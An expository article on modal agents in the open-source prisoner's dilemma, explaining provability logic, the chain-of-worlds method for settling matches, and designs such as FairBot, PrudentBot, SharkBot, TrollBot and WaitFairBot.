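A solution, or fixed point, is a formula without x that makes the equation hold when substituted for x. The fixed-point theorem of GL guarantees that a solution exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved the theorem independently in 1975.

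*Fixed-point theorem.* If a formula A(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula H that does not contain p such that GL proves H ↔ A(H).

Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* gives two examples with well-known solutions. The equation p ↔ □p describes a Henkin sentence, and its solution is ⊤. The equation p ↔ ¬□p describes a sentence equivalent to the statement that it is unprovable, like the one Gödel used for his first incompleteness theorem. Its solution is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent.

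A second theorem shows that there is only one solution.

*Uniqueness theorem.* If A(p) is modalized in p, and PA proves both H ↔ A(H) and J ↔ A(J), then PA proves H ↔ J.

H and J may be different texts, but PA proves that they are either both true or both false. The theorem covers every sentence of arithmetic, including those that GL can't express, such as "FairBot cooperates with the reversed program", which is a very long sentence about code numbers. By the definitions of the two programs, that sentence satisfies the match's equation, so PA proves that it is equivalent to the short solution in GL. Uniqueness fails without the box, since every sentence satisfies p ↔ p, the equation for two copiers.

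Both theorems also hold for systems of several equations, as *A primer on provability logic* explains. This covers programs of higher rank, which add equations for their reference programs. For PrudentBot against FairBot, let a mean "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot", b "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot", and c "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot". The system is:

- a ↔ □b ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬c)
- b ↔ □a
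- c ↔ □⊥

The last equation is FairBot's formula with ⊥ in place of the opponent's cooperation, because DefectBot never cooperates. In general, each extra match replaces one of the players with a program of lower rank, so the list of equations always ends.

Every match between modal agents therefore has exactly one outcome, which anyone can work out from the two agents' formulas without reading either program. The programming language and the length of the code make no difference.

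### Why CliqueBot is not a modal agent

Barasz and colleagues call two programs *behaviourally equivalent* if, for every opponent, PA proves that they take the same action against it. A modal agent always takes the same action against behaviourally equivalent opponents. Its action depends on a list of statements such as "the opponent cooperates with me" and "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot". If a behaviourally equivalent program replaces the opponent, PA proves that each new statement is equivalent to the old one. Provably equivalent statements can be substituted for each other even inside boxes, so the agent's action stays the same.

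CliqueBot fails this test. Suppose a programmer writes a second program that stores CliqueBot's text and cooperates only with opponents that have exactly that text. This program takes the same action as CliqueBot against every opponent, so the two are behaviourally equivalent. But CliqueBot cooperates with its own copy and defects against the second program, whose text is different. It is therefore not a modal agent, and no formula of this kind describes it. (The second program does cooperate with CliqueBot, and so gets 0.)

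Two programs are behaviourally equivalent only if PA proves that they always take the same action. For example, the program x ↔ □⊥ cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction. Since PA is consistent, the program always defects, just like DefectBot, but PA can't prove this because doing so would amount to proving its own consistency. An opponent that cooperates if and only if PA proves that the other side defects therefore cooperates with DefectBot and defects against x ↔ □⊥.

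### The chain of worlds

To find the outcome, we evaluate the equations on a chain of worlds, numbered levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each level "sees" only the levels below it. Every formula is true or false at each level, according to these rules:

- ⊤ is true at every level and ⊥ is false at every level.
- "Not", "and", "or" and "if … then" work within each level as they do in an ordinary truth table.
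- □φ is true at level n if φ is true at every level below n.
- The letter for a program's action has the same value as the program's formula.

No levels lie below level 0, so every boxed formula is true there, even □⊥. In the equations, actions occur only inside boxes, so the values of the boxes determine both programs' actions at level 0. Those actions determine the boxes at level 1, which determine the actions at level 1, and so on. Each step has only one possible result, so a match has only one outcome. For the copier and its opposite, the procedure fails at level 0 because each program's action there depends on the other's.

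Level 0 represents the case in which PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. PA cannot rule this case out because it cannot prove its own consistency. Every proof search succeeds at level 0, so each program takes the action it would take after finding a proof. FairBot cooperates here and the reversed program defects, though either action may change at higher levels.

### Three matches

**FairBot against FairBot.** The equations are x ↔ □y and y ↔ □x.

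| Level | □y | □x | First FairBot | Second FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | true | true | C | C |

Both programs cooperate at level 0, so both boxes are still true at level 1 and the programs cooperate again. The same happens at every later level, so the outcome is (C, C). This calculation agrees with the proof from Löb's theorem, but takes two lines and needs no special sentence. Two reversed programs defect at level 0 and keep defecting for the same reason.

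**FairBot against DefectBot.** The equations are x ↔ □y and y ↔ ⊥.

| Level | □y | FairBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | D | D |
| 2 | false | D | D |

FairBot cooperates at level 0 because every statement counts as provable there. DefectBot defects at level 0, so □y, the statement that DefectBot provably cooperates, is false at every level from 1 up. FairBot therefore defects at those levels, and the outcome is (D, D).

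**FairBot against the reversed program.** The equations are x ↔ □y and y ↔ ¬□¬x.

| Level | □y | □¬x | FairBot | Reversed program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | false | D | C |
| 2 | false | false | D | C |

At level 0 each program acts as if it had found its proof, so FairBot cooperates and the reversed program defects. At level 1 it is therefore no longer provable that FairBot defects or that the reversed program cooperates. Both searches fail, and both programs switch to their default actions. The outcome is (D, C), which agrees with the earlier argument.

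The match between FairBot and the contrary program takes one more level to settle. Its equations are x ↔ □y and y ↔ ¬□x.

| Level | □y | □x | FairBot | Contrary program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | true | D | D |
| 2 | false | false | D | C |
| 3 | false | false | D | C |

The outcome is again (D, C). *Modal combat* uses the same match as an example and correctly finds that the contrary program's cooperation is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, but mistakenly calls this formula false. The formula means that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, which is true if PA is sound, so the contrary program cooperates.

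### Why the values settle

The tables above stop after a few levels, although the chain has infinitely many. Two facts justify stopping.

First, each boxed formula can change only once, from true to false. □φ is true at level 0 and stays true as long as φ is true at every lower level. If φ is false at some level, □φ is false at every level above it.

Second, if nothing changes from one level to the next, nothing changes at any later level. Suppose every box has the same value at level n+1 as at level n. The boxes determine the actions, so the actions and the formulas inside the boxes also have the same values at both levels. If □φ is true at level n+1, then φ is true at level n and therefore also at level n+1, so □φ is still true at level n+2. Boxes that are already false stay false. So nothing changes at level n+2 or, by the same argument, at any later level.

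Each new level must therefore turn at least one box from true to false until the table settles. If the equations contain N different boxed formulas, counting nested ones separately, nothing changes after level N. FairBot's match with the contrary program has two boxed formulas and settles at level 2, the latest level this bound allows. The system for PrudentBot against FairBot has four (□a, □b, □⊥ and the long one), so it must settle by level 4.

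Arbital's article on the fixed-point theorem gives a slightly tighter bound, stating that a solution differs from its final value at fewer levels than there are boxes. The article's own example shows that the bound should be "at most" the number of boxes. The equation p ↔ ¬□p has one box, and its solution is false only at level 0 and true at all later levels.

Stopping early requires checking that the boxes, and not just the actions, have stopped changing. The match between the program x ↔ □□y and DefectBot shows why.

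| Level | □y | □□y | Program | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | true | C | D |
| 2 | false | false | D | D |
| 3 | false | false | D | D |

The program cooperates with DefectBot at levels 0 and 1 but defects from level 2 on, because the inner box changes at level 1, which changes the outer box at level 2. Two consecutive levels with the same actions are therefore not enough to settle a match.

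### Which theory proves the outcome

The table also shows how strong a theory must be to prove each action. The statement □⊥, "PA proves a contradiction", is true only at level 0. The statement □□⊥ is true at levels 0 and 1, and each further box adds a level. PA+1 adds the axiom ¬□⊥, so it excludes level 0. PA+2 adds the axiom that Barasz and colleagues write as ¬□□⊥, so it also excludes level 1. In general, PA+n excludes all levels below n.

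PA proves a statement about a match between modal agents exactly when the statement is true at every level, and PA+n proves it exactly when it is true at level n and every level above. So if n is the first level from which an agent's action stays the same, proving that the agent takes that action requires PA+n.

| Statement | True from level | Weakest theory that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with FairBot | 0 | PA |
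| FairBot defects against DefectBot | 1 | PA+1 |
| FairBot defects against the reversed program | 1 | PA+1 |
| The reversed program cooperates with FairBot | 1 | PA+1 |
| FairBot defects against the contrary program | 1 | PA+1 |
| The contrary program cooperates with FairBot | 2 | PA+2 |
| The program x ↔ □□y defects against DefectBot | 2 | PA+2 |

The lasting value is the action the program really takes, because if the value holds from level n on, PA+n proves it, and PA+n is sound if PA is. The values at lower levels describe cases in which PA, or one of the theories just above it, is inconsistent. These cases do not occur, but a program that searches for proofs in PA cannot rule them out.

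PrudentBot uses PA+1 to check that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The last line of the table shows why it cooperates with FairBot but not with x ↔ □□y. Each additional box requires a stronger theory for this check, so x ↔ □□□y needs PA+3.

### Listing the simplest programs

Since the formula determines how a modal agent acts, we can list all agents up to a given complexity. A reply to *Is there only one FairBot* does this for agents of rank 0 with no nested boxes. Such an agent's action can depend only on □y, □¬y and □⊥. This leaves four cases:

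- PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and does not prove that it defects.
- PA proves that the opponent defects, and does not prove that it cooperates.
- PA proves neither.
- PA proves both, in which case PA is inconsistent.

An agent of this kind chooses C or D for each case, so there are 2⁴ = 16 of them, not counting different ways of writing the same formula. An unexploitable agent must defect when PA proves that the opponent defects, since DefectBot is such an opponent. It must also defect when PA proves neither action. Otherwise the program x ↔ □⊥ exploits it, because that program always defects but PA can't prove that it does. Either action is allowed in the two remaining cases, so there are four unexploitable agents.

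| Formula | When it cooperates | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| x ↔ ⊥ | never | D |
| x ↔ □⊥ | if PA is inconsistent | D |
| x ↔ □y ∧ ¬□⊥ | if PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates | D |
| x ↔ □y | if PA proves that the opponent cooperates | C |

Only FairBot, in the last row, cooperates with its own copy. The agent in the third row differs from FairBot only in requiring PA to be consistent. Although PA is consistent, this requirement makes the agent defect at level 0. At level 1, neither the agent nor its copy then has a proof that the other cooperates, and both defect at every level. For two such programs to cooperate, each must cooperate even if PA is inconsistent, because PA can't prove its own consistency.

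### Software

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, also wrote a program called *provability* that calculates what two modal agents do against each other. They published it on GitHub, and they and their co-authors used it to check the paper's results.

It is not obvious that such a program will be fast. *A primer on provability logic* notes that deciding whether GL proves a given formula is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and no known method is fast in every case. The primer suggests that the program may manage because the formulas are mostly short. A match is also easier than the general problem. A formula with free letters may require checking many combinations of values, but the equations of a match determine every letter, so there is only one table to fill in. The table needs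 at most one more level than there are boxed formulas, and each level takes a single pass through the equations.

In 2015 two researchers extended the program to agents that choose an action by proving what would follow from it. For one decision problem, the program's output contradicted a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard. They rechecked the proof and found a mistake.

A more recent project, A. M. Berns's *Formalized Agent Foundations* (2026), checks the theory itself. It is a library for the proof checker Lean 4 that formalises the modal agents of the 2014 paper, which have no limit on proof length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) covers programs with such a limit and describes Berns's library as the closest earlier work. The library lacks an evaluator, the component that Duclaux and colleagues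 use to define what a program does when it runs.

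## Designing a program that is safe, cooperative and selective

FairBot is unexploitable and cooperates with programs written quite differently from itself, but it earns only 2 against CooperateBot, when it could earn 3 by defecting. In the LessWrong summary of their paper, Barasz and colleagues write that a better program should be unexploitable, cooperate with itself and with FairBot, and defect against CooperateBot and many similarly exploitable programs.

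Safety and cooperation are enough for a program equilibrium. Nobody can get a payoff of 3 against an unexploitable program, so if two such programs cooperate, neither programmer can do better than 2 by submitting a different one. Selectivity matters when the opponent can be exploited.

It was not obvious that one program could meet all three aims. An earlier agent, Masquerade, came close but did not cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found nothing better until it had software to calculate the results of matches.

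### Is it wrong to exploit CooperateBot?

Barasz and colleagues argue that praising FairBot for rewarding an opponent that trusts it blindly treats programs too much like people. They give a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and must decide whether to go out, which would infect your friends and so help the virus. The virus could mutate and make you so ill that you go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak. Cold viruses almost never do this, so with suitable payoffs you are in a prisoner's dilemma with a CooperateBot. Hardly anyone would infect their friends to repay the virus for cooperating.

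The world has no built-in division between agents and non-agents. Anything whose behavior doesn't depend on your decision can be described as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot in some game. The LessWrong summary warns against making concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on you.

The paper acknowledges two limits to the example. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, it might be worth negotiating with. And if you cared about viruses as much as about healthy friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

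The LessWrong post *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) makes the opposing view precise, though it concedes that "playing fair isn't playing to win". It defines *betraying* an opponent as defecting even though there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. A fair player defects if and only if it cannot rule out that its opponent will betray it. This is Payor's condition in words, so it is equivalent to FairBot's. FairBot never betrays anyone, but a program that meets the third aim betrays CooperateBot.

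Whether betrayal is a fault depends on what the payoffs include. If they already count everything the programmer cares about, including the opponent's welfare, then 3 is better than 2 and the match itself gives no reason to cooperate. Other matches could still give one, because a third program might read the code and punish any program that exploits CooperateBot. But the programmer would then need some idea of which opponents the program is likely to face.

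### PrudentBot

PrudentBot (PB) cooperates with an opponent X exactly when X passes two tests. The first, taken from FairBot, is that PA proves that X cooperates with PB. The second is that PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot (DB), a program that always defects. The formula is PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)). If PA is sound, the first test alone makes PrudentBot unexploitable. The second makes it defect against opponents that would also cooperate with DefectBot.

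To settle a match, we first work out how the opponent treats DefectBot, then put the result into the second test.

| Opponent X | X cooperates with DefectBot if and only if | Second test becomes | PB(X) becomes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | □□⊥ | □□⊥ | (D, C) |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | ⊤ | □⊥ | (D, D) |
| FairBot | □⊥ | ⊤ | □FB(PB) | (C, C) |
| PrudentBot | □⊥ | ⊤ | □PB(PB) | (C, C) |

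CooperateBot passes the first test, but it passes the second only if PA+1 proves that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. This is false, so PA+1 could prove it only if PA+1 were inconsistent, which □□⊥ expresses. Since PA+1 is consistent, PrudentBot defects and gets 3. Proving that PrudentBot defects requires PA+2, because □□⊥ is still true at level 1 of the chain of worlds.

DefectBot passes the second test, because it defects against everyone, including its own copy. It fails the first, so both programs defect.

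FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves a contradiction. The second test therefore requires PA to prove ¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥, which it does because every statement implies itself. PrudentBot's definition then reduces to PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB), and FairBot's definition gives FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB). These two equivalences form a Löbian circle, so both programs cooperate.

When PrudentBot plays its own copy, the second test depends on how PrudentBot treats DefectBot. The second row of the table shows this as □⊥, the same as for FairBot, so the second test succeeds again. This leaves PB(PB) ↔ □PB(PB), and by Löb's theorem both copies cooperate.

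The next table covers the main programs introduced so far. Each number is the payoff to the program on the left, so 3 means the outcome is (D, C), 2 means (C, C), 1 means (D, D) and 0 means (C, D). The reversed program is x ↔ ¬□¬y and the contrary program is x ↔ ¬□y.

| | Cooperate | Defect | Clique | Fair | Reversed | Contrary | x ↔ □□y | Prudent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
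| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Reversed program** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Contrary program** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **x ↔ □□y** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

PrudentBot's scores differ from FairBot's in two columns, with one point more against CooperateBot and one point less against x ↔ □□y. Using a stronger theory in PrudentBot's second test would recover the lost point.

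### Why the second test needs PA+1

A program that uses PA for both tests cooperates with X if and only if □X(program) ∧ □¬X(DB). Against FairBot, the second test requires PA to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. That statement is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA, which PA does not prove, so the test fails and the program defects. FairBot then finds no proof that the program cooperates, and defects too.

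The program also defects against its own copy. It cooperates with DefectBot only if PA is inconsistent, so PA cannot prove that it defects against DefectBot. Each copy therefore fails the other's second test, and both defect and get 1.

This variant defects against every modal agent. The general reason, given in a comment under the LessWrong summary, is that PA cannot prove both that a modal agent cooperates with one opponent and that it defects against another. Every boxed formula is true at level 0, so a modal agent takes the same action there against every opponent. Anything PA proves must also hold at level 0, so no modal agent can pass both of the variant's tests, which require PA to prove that the agent cooperates with the variant and defects against DefectBot. PA+1 excludes level 0, so PrudentBot can find a difference between the agent's two actions.

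Barasz and colleagues note that replacing PA+1 with PA+n in the second test, for a large n, lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe, since the first test is unchanged. For example, standard PrudentBot defects against a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1, because proving that this FairBot defects against DefectBot requires PA+2.

Two PrudentBots may also use different pairs of theories. Suppose one uses PA+a for the first test and PA+b for the second, and the other uses PA+c and PA+d. In the discussion of the LessWrong summary, one of the paper's authors says the condition for cooperation is that each program's second theory proves the consistency of the other's first theory, so b must be greater than c, and d greater than a. A PrudentBot with PA and PA+1 therefore fails to cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2. A PrudentBot with PA and PA+100 cooperates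 with both of these, and also with one that uses PA+99 and PA+1000. The same author would submit a version of this kind, with PA for the first test and PA+N for the second.

### Why PrudentBot needs a third program

Barasz and colleagues prove that no program can meet the aims if it leaves DefectBot out and looks only at how the opponent acts in the match itself.

*Theorem.* If X is a modal agent of rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

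Let φ be X's formula, with a blank for the opponent's action towards X. The proof compares what goes into the blank in the two matches.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X(CB) ↔ φ(⊤) | CooperateBot always cooperates |
| 2 | X(FB) ↔ φ(□X(FB)) | FairBot cooperates if and only if □X(FB) |
| 3 | X(FB) | the assumption |
| 4 | □X(FB) | necessitation, line 3 |
| 5 | □X(FB) ↔ ⊤ | line 4 |
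| 6 | X(FB) ↔ φ(⊤) | lines 2 and 5 |
| 7 | X(CB) | lines 1, 3 and 6 |

Once PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. The information available to X is then the same for FairBot as for CooperateBot, namely that the opponent provably cooperates, so X must play the same move against both.

The argument can assume that PA *proves* X's cooperation because FairBot cooperates with X only if such a proof exists. FairBot therefore defects against any rank-0 agent that defects against CooperateBot. To tell FairBot and CooperateBot apart, a modal agent has to check how they treat a third program. DefectBot is a good test case because it is simple and FairBot and CooperateBot treat it differently.

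### Attempts to do without DefectBot

Several people have nevertheless tried to remove DefectBot from the definition. *Yet More Modal Combat*, a LessWrong post, objects that PrudentBot relies on a hypothetical situation that differs from the real one. If the players are physical computers, an opponent that found DefectBot's code where PrudentBot's should be might treat the anomaly as more important than the game. A reader replies that this does not happen in the formal model. The second test checks what the opponent does against DefectBot and does not suppose that PrudentBot has become DefectBot.

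The post's own design uses a weak theory W and a strong theory S. The agent defects if W proves that the opponent cooperates. Otherwise, it cooperates if S proves that the opponent cooperates, and defects if not. This is meant to exploit opponents whose cooperation is easy to prove and cooperate with those whose cooperation is harder to prove. With W = PA and S = PA+1, the formula is x ↔ ¬□y ∧ □(¬□⊥ → y). According to the post, the agent is unexploitable, defects against CooperateBot, and cooperates with itself and some FairBots.

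The formula refers to no third program, so the agent has rank 0 and the theorem applies. Since the agent defects against CooperateBot, it cannot reach cooperation with FairBot. The calculation gives the same result. Each pair lists the two-system agent's action first.

| Level | Against its own copy | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (D, D) | (D, C) |
| 1 | (C, C) | (D, D) |
| 2 | (C, C) | (D, D) |
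| 3 | (C, C) | (D, D) |

The agent does cooperate with itself. Against FairBot, as a comment under *Yet More Modal Combat* also points out, both programs defect.

Giving FairBot a stronger theory does not help, contrary to the post's suggestion. Suppose a FairBot using some theory T cooperates with the two-system agent. It has then found a proof in T that the agent cooperates, and PA can check that proof line by line. PA therefore proves that FairBot cooperates, so the agent's weak search succeeds and the agent defects. The proof in T then has a false conclusion, which is impossible if T is sound. This argument fails only if W is too weak to check such a proof. In the case the post mentions, W proves nothing, so the agent is a FairBot that uses S.

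The discussion of the LessWrong summary contains another proposal of rank 0. The program cooperates if PA proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and does not prove "if I defect, my opponent cooperates". It is unexploitable, cooperates with a copy of itself and defects against CooperateBot, but FairBot defects against it.

The proposer suggests that the fault lies with FairBot. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would find a proof of anything and behave like CooperateBot, so the rational response would be to defect. FairBot cannot prove that PA is consistent, so it cannot prove that a prudent opponent will cooperate. On this view, FairBot defects against its opponent because the opponent would exploit it if PA were inconsistent. One of the paper's authors finds this view interesting but still thinks that a good decision theory should cooperate with FairBot. The theorem does not settle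 this disagreement, because it shows only that a rank-0 program must give up one of the aims. In payoffs, however, the proposed program gets 1 against FairBot, where PrudentBot gets 2, and does no better than PrudentBot against CooperateBot.

### SharkBot and "Payorian PrudentBot"

The comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* contain two further designs. Both start from Payor's condition, □(□x → y), and add a test of what the opponent would do if the program itself provably defected. The first design is called SharkBot. The commenter who proposed it finds the choice of DefectBot "a little hacked" and thinks it matters whether the opponent would respond to SharkBot's own defection by defecting against it.

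SharkBot cooperates exactly when Payor's condition holds and PA does not prove both that the opponent cooperates and that SharkBot provably defects. In symbols, x ↔ □(□x → y) ∧ ¬□(y ∧ □¬x). The proposer was "pretty sure" that SharkBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot.

It does defect against CooperateBot, so the theorem rules out cooperation with FairBot. The calculation gives a worse result than mutual defection.

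| Level | SharkBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C |
| 1 | D | D |
| 2 | C | D |
| 3 | C | D |

Against FairBot, SharkBot cooperates while FairBot defects, so SharkBot gets 0. Any condition of the form ¬□φ fails at level 0, including SharkBot's second condition, so SharkBot defects there and □x is false at every higher level. At those levels, □x → y is true only because □x is false, whatever FairBot does. Two SharkBots defect against each other.

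Another reader preferred SharkBot's default for a practical reason. If SharkBot runs out of time on its second test, it cooperates, because it hasn't proved that it can defect without retaliation. If a program instead cooperates only after proving that the opponent would retaliate, it defects when it runs out of time. With little computing power, such a program would often defect against opponents sophisticated enough to defect back.

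The post proposed a program of that second kind, called "Payorian PrudentBot". It cooperates exactly when it can prove both that the opponent cooperates if there is a proof that this program cooperates, and that the opponent defects if there is a proof that this program defects. The formula is x ↔ □((□x → y) ∧ (□¬x → ¬y)).

The author later noticed a problem while working through a match between a Payorian FairBot and DefectBot. Proving that FairBot defects there requires assuming that PA is consistent. Payorian PrudentBot would need the same assumption inside its own proof search, where it considers how FairBot responds to defection, and assuming consistency from outside the match does not make it available there. The author called the problem apparently fatal and thought it was why the original PrudentBot uses PA+1.

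The same problem arises with every opponent, not only FairBot. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove both that Payorian PrudentBot cooperates and that it defects. The two tests would then require the opponent to both cooperate and defect in the same match, which is impossible. So if an opponent passes both tests, PA is consistent, and PA can prove this implication. A proof in PA that an opponent passes both tests would therefore yield a proof in PA of its own consistency, and PA has no such proof. As a result, Payorian PrudentBot defects against every opponent, including its own copy.

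One could write the consistency assumption into the search, as PrudentBot does, and use x ↔ □(¬□⊥ → (□x → y) ∧ (□¬x → ¬y)). This program cooperates with itself and with FairBot. But it has rank 0, so by the theorem it must also cooperate with CooperateBot, and the calculation confirms this. In that match PA never proves that the program defects, so the test of how the opponent would respond to defection has no effect.

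The post's author gave up writing modal agents directly and now hopes to start with an algorithm that reports the consequences of each action, then describe that algorithm in provability logic. Another participant expects a clean version of PrudentBot to exist but has not found the right translation. Such a version would have to use a third program or not be a modal agent.

### Is there only one FairBot?

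The failed designs raise the question of how much freedom rank 0 leaves the designer. In 2026 *Is there only one FairBot* asked whether every unexploitable rank-0 agent that cooperates with itself is equivalent to FairBot. The reply that proposed the already familiar counterexample x ↔ □□y also lists the FairBot that uses PA+1 and the programs with three or more boxes in front of y.

PrudentBot defects against the program x ↔ □□y because PA+1 cannot prove that the program defects against DefectBot. In their match, PrudentBot defects from level 2 on and the program defects from level 4 on. Each gets a payoff of 1, although both cooperate with FairBot.

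transhumanist atom understander, a LessWrong user, explains PrudentBot's defection in terms of safety. If PA+1 cannot prove that a program defects against DefectBot, it cannot prove that the program is unexploitable. That is correct, but it does not separate x ↔ □□y from FairBot. PA+1 cannot prove that FairBot is unexploitable either. Consider an opponent that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. PA+1 proves that this opponent defects, but it takes PA+2 to prove that FairBot defects against it. PrudentBot's second test is narrower than a test for unexploitability, and FairBot passes it because the test concerns DefectBot alone.

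The two-system agent in *Yet More Modal Combat* also answers the question, and it differs more sharply from FairBot. It has rank 0, is unexploitable if PA+1 is sound, and cooperates with itself, but it exploits CooperateBot. Knowing that a program is unexploitable and cooperates with itself is therefore not enough to determine how it treats an opponent that always cooperates.

Each extra box takes a stronger theory to check, so whichever PA+n PrudentBot uses for its second test, it still defects against the program of this form with n+1 boxes in front of y.

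## Why no program is best against every opponent

No program is free of PrudentBot's gaps and earns at least as much against each opponent as any other program could. This is true even if the contest is limited to modal agents.

### Opponents that read the text

For any program X proposed as the best, Barasz and colleagues' counterexample is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X gets at most 1 against this opponent, while a program that always defects and whose source code differs from X's gets 3. An opponent can reward or punish any feature of the code in the same way, even the spelling in a comment.

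Economists had found related limits earlier. In *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, Anderlini (1990) proved that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. For example, suppose a machine M always stops and wins at Matching Pennies if it matches its opponent's coin. The opponent can run M on the opponent's own code and play the opposite of M's choice, so M fails to match.

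This argument does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where DefectBot always makes the best reply to the opponent's action. In that game, no program is best against every opponent because some opponents choose their action based on the program they face.

Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, reached a milder conclusion. Rational play is possible when limited to certain solvable games and rational opponents, and the outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. It is also possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each needs its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them. The problem persists when the game is repeated. According to *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996), some computable strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma have no computable best response.

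### TrollBot

Modal agents cannot compare texts, so none of them can single out X by its spelling. But they can single it out by its behaviour. TrollBot, an example from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot:

TrollBot(X) ↔ □X(DB).

CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot. FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against them and they get 1. To get more than 1 against TrollBot, a program must cooperate with DefectBot, and it loses a point in that match by doing so. So no program is best against both DefectBot and TrollBot.

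More generally, Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents X and Y act differently against some modal agent W, then some modal agent Z cooperates with X and defects against Y. The chain of worlds shows how to build Z. Suppose X cooperates with W and Y defects. Both actions settle at some level n, so PA+n proves that X cooperates with W but not that Y does. Let Z cooperate with exactly those opponents that PA+n proves to cooperate with W. If instead X defects and Y cooperates, let Z cooperate with exactly those opponents that PA+n proves to defect against W.

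Any difference in behaviour can therefore lose a program points against some opponent, even if it earned the program points against W. One example is the difference that earns PrudentBot an extra point against CooperateBot, as a match below shows.

### JustBot

One could still try to rank programs by how they do against modal agents alone. JustBot shows what such a ranking would miss. It cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*:

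JustBot(X) ↔ □X(FB).

FairBot uses the same condition, so JustBot and FairBot take the same action against every opponent. Unlike FairBot, though, JustBot bases its action on how the opponent treats FairBot rather than on how the opponent treats JustBot itself.

A modal agent cannot exploit JustBot, because it treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike and so cooperates with JustBot if it cooperates with FairBot. But a programmer can write a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text and defects against everything else. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it and gets 0. FairBot gets 2 against the same program. A test that uses only modal opponents would give FairBot and JustBot the same score, although only FairBot is unexploitable.

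### WaitFairBot

The third difficulty is that a modal agent can only see so far. Barasz and colleagues define a family of programs, one for each whole number K:

WaitFairBot_K(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WaitFairBot_K)),

where □ᴷ stands for K boxes in a row. WaitFairBot_K cooperates if and only if PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates and, in addition, PA+K is consistent. The added condition is true, but PA+K cannot prove it.

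For K = 0 the formula becomes y ↔ ¬□⊥ ∧ □x, which is FairBot with the added condition that PA is consistent. The table shows WaitFairBot₀'s matches against the ordinary FairBot, x ↔ □y, and against a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1, x ↔ □(¬□⊥ → y). Each pair lists FairBot's action first.

| Level | FairBot with PA | FairBot with PA+1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (C, D) | (C, D) |
| 1 | (D, C) | (C, C) |
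| 2 | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| 3 | (D, D) | (C, C) |

WaitFairBot₀ defects at level 0 because its proviso is false there. The ordinary FairBot then has no proof that its opponent cooperates, so it defects from level 1 on, and WaitFairBot₀ defects from level 2 on. The FairBot that uses PA+1 ignores level 0, so it and WaitFairBot₀ cooperate with each other.

A stronger theory can solve the problem for one K, but no stronger theory solves it for every K. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. They omitted the full proof for space, but a footnote outlines the argument, which works out as follows.

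1. A modal agent's action settles. So if X defects against DefectBot, there is a level n from which it always does.
2. WaitFairBot_K defects at levels 0 to K against everyone, because its proviso is false at those levels.
3. A modal agent's action at any level depends only on what happens at lower levels. Up to level K, X therefore acts towards WaitFairBot_K exactly as it acts towards DefectBot. If K is at least n, X defects at level K.
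4. Above level K, WaitFairBot_K cooperates only if X has cooperated at every level from K up. X has already failed this test, so WaitFairBot_K defects there too, and X goes on treating it like DefectBot.

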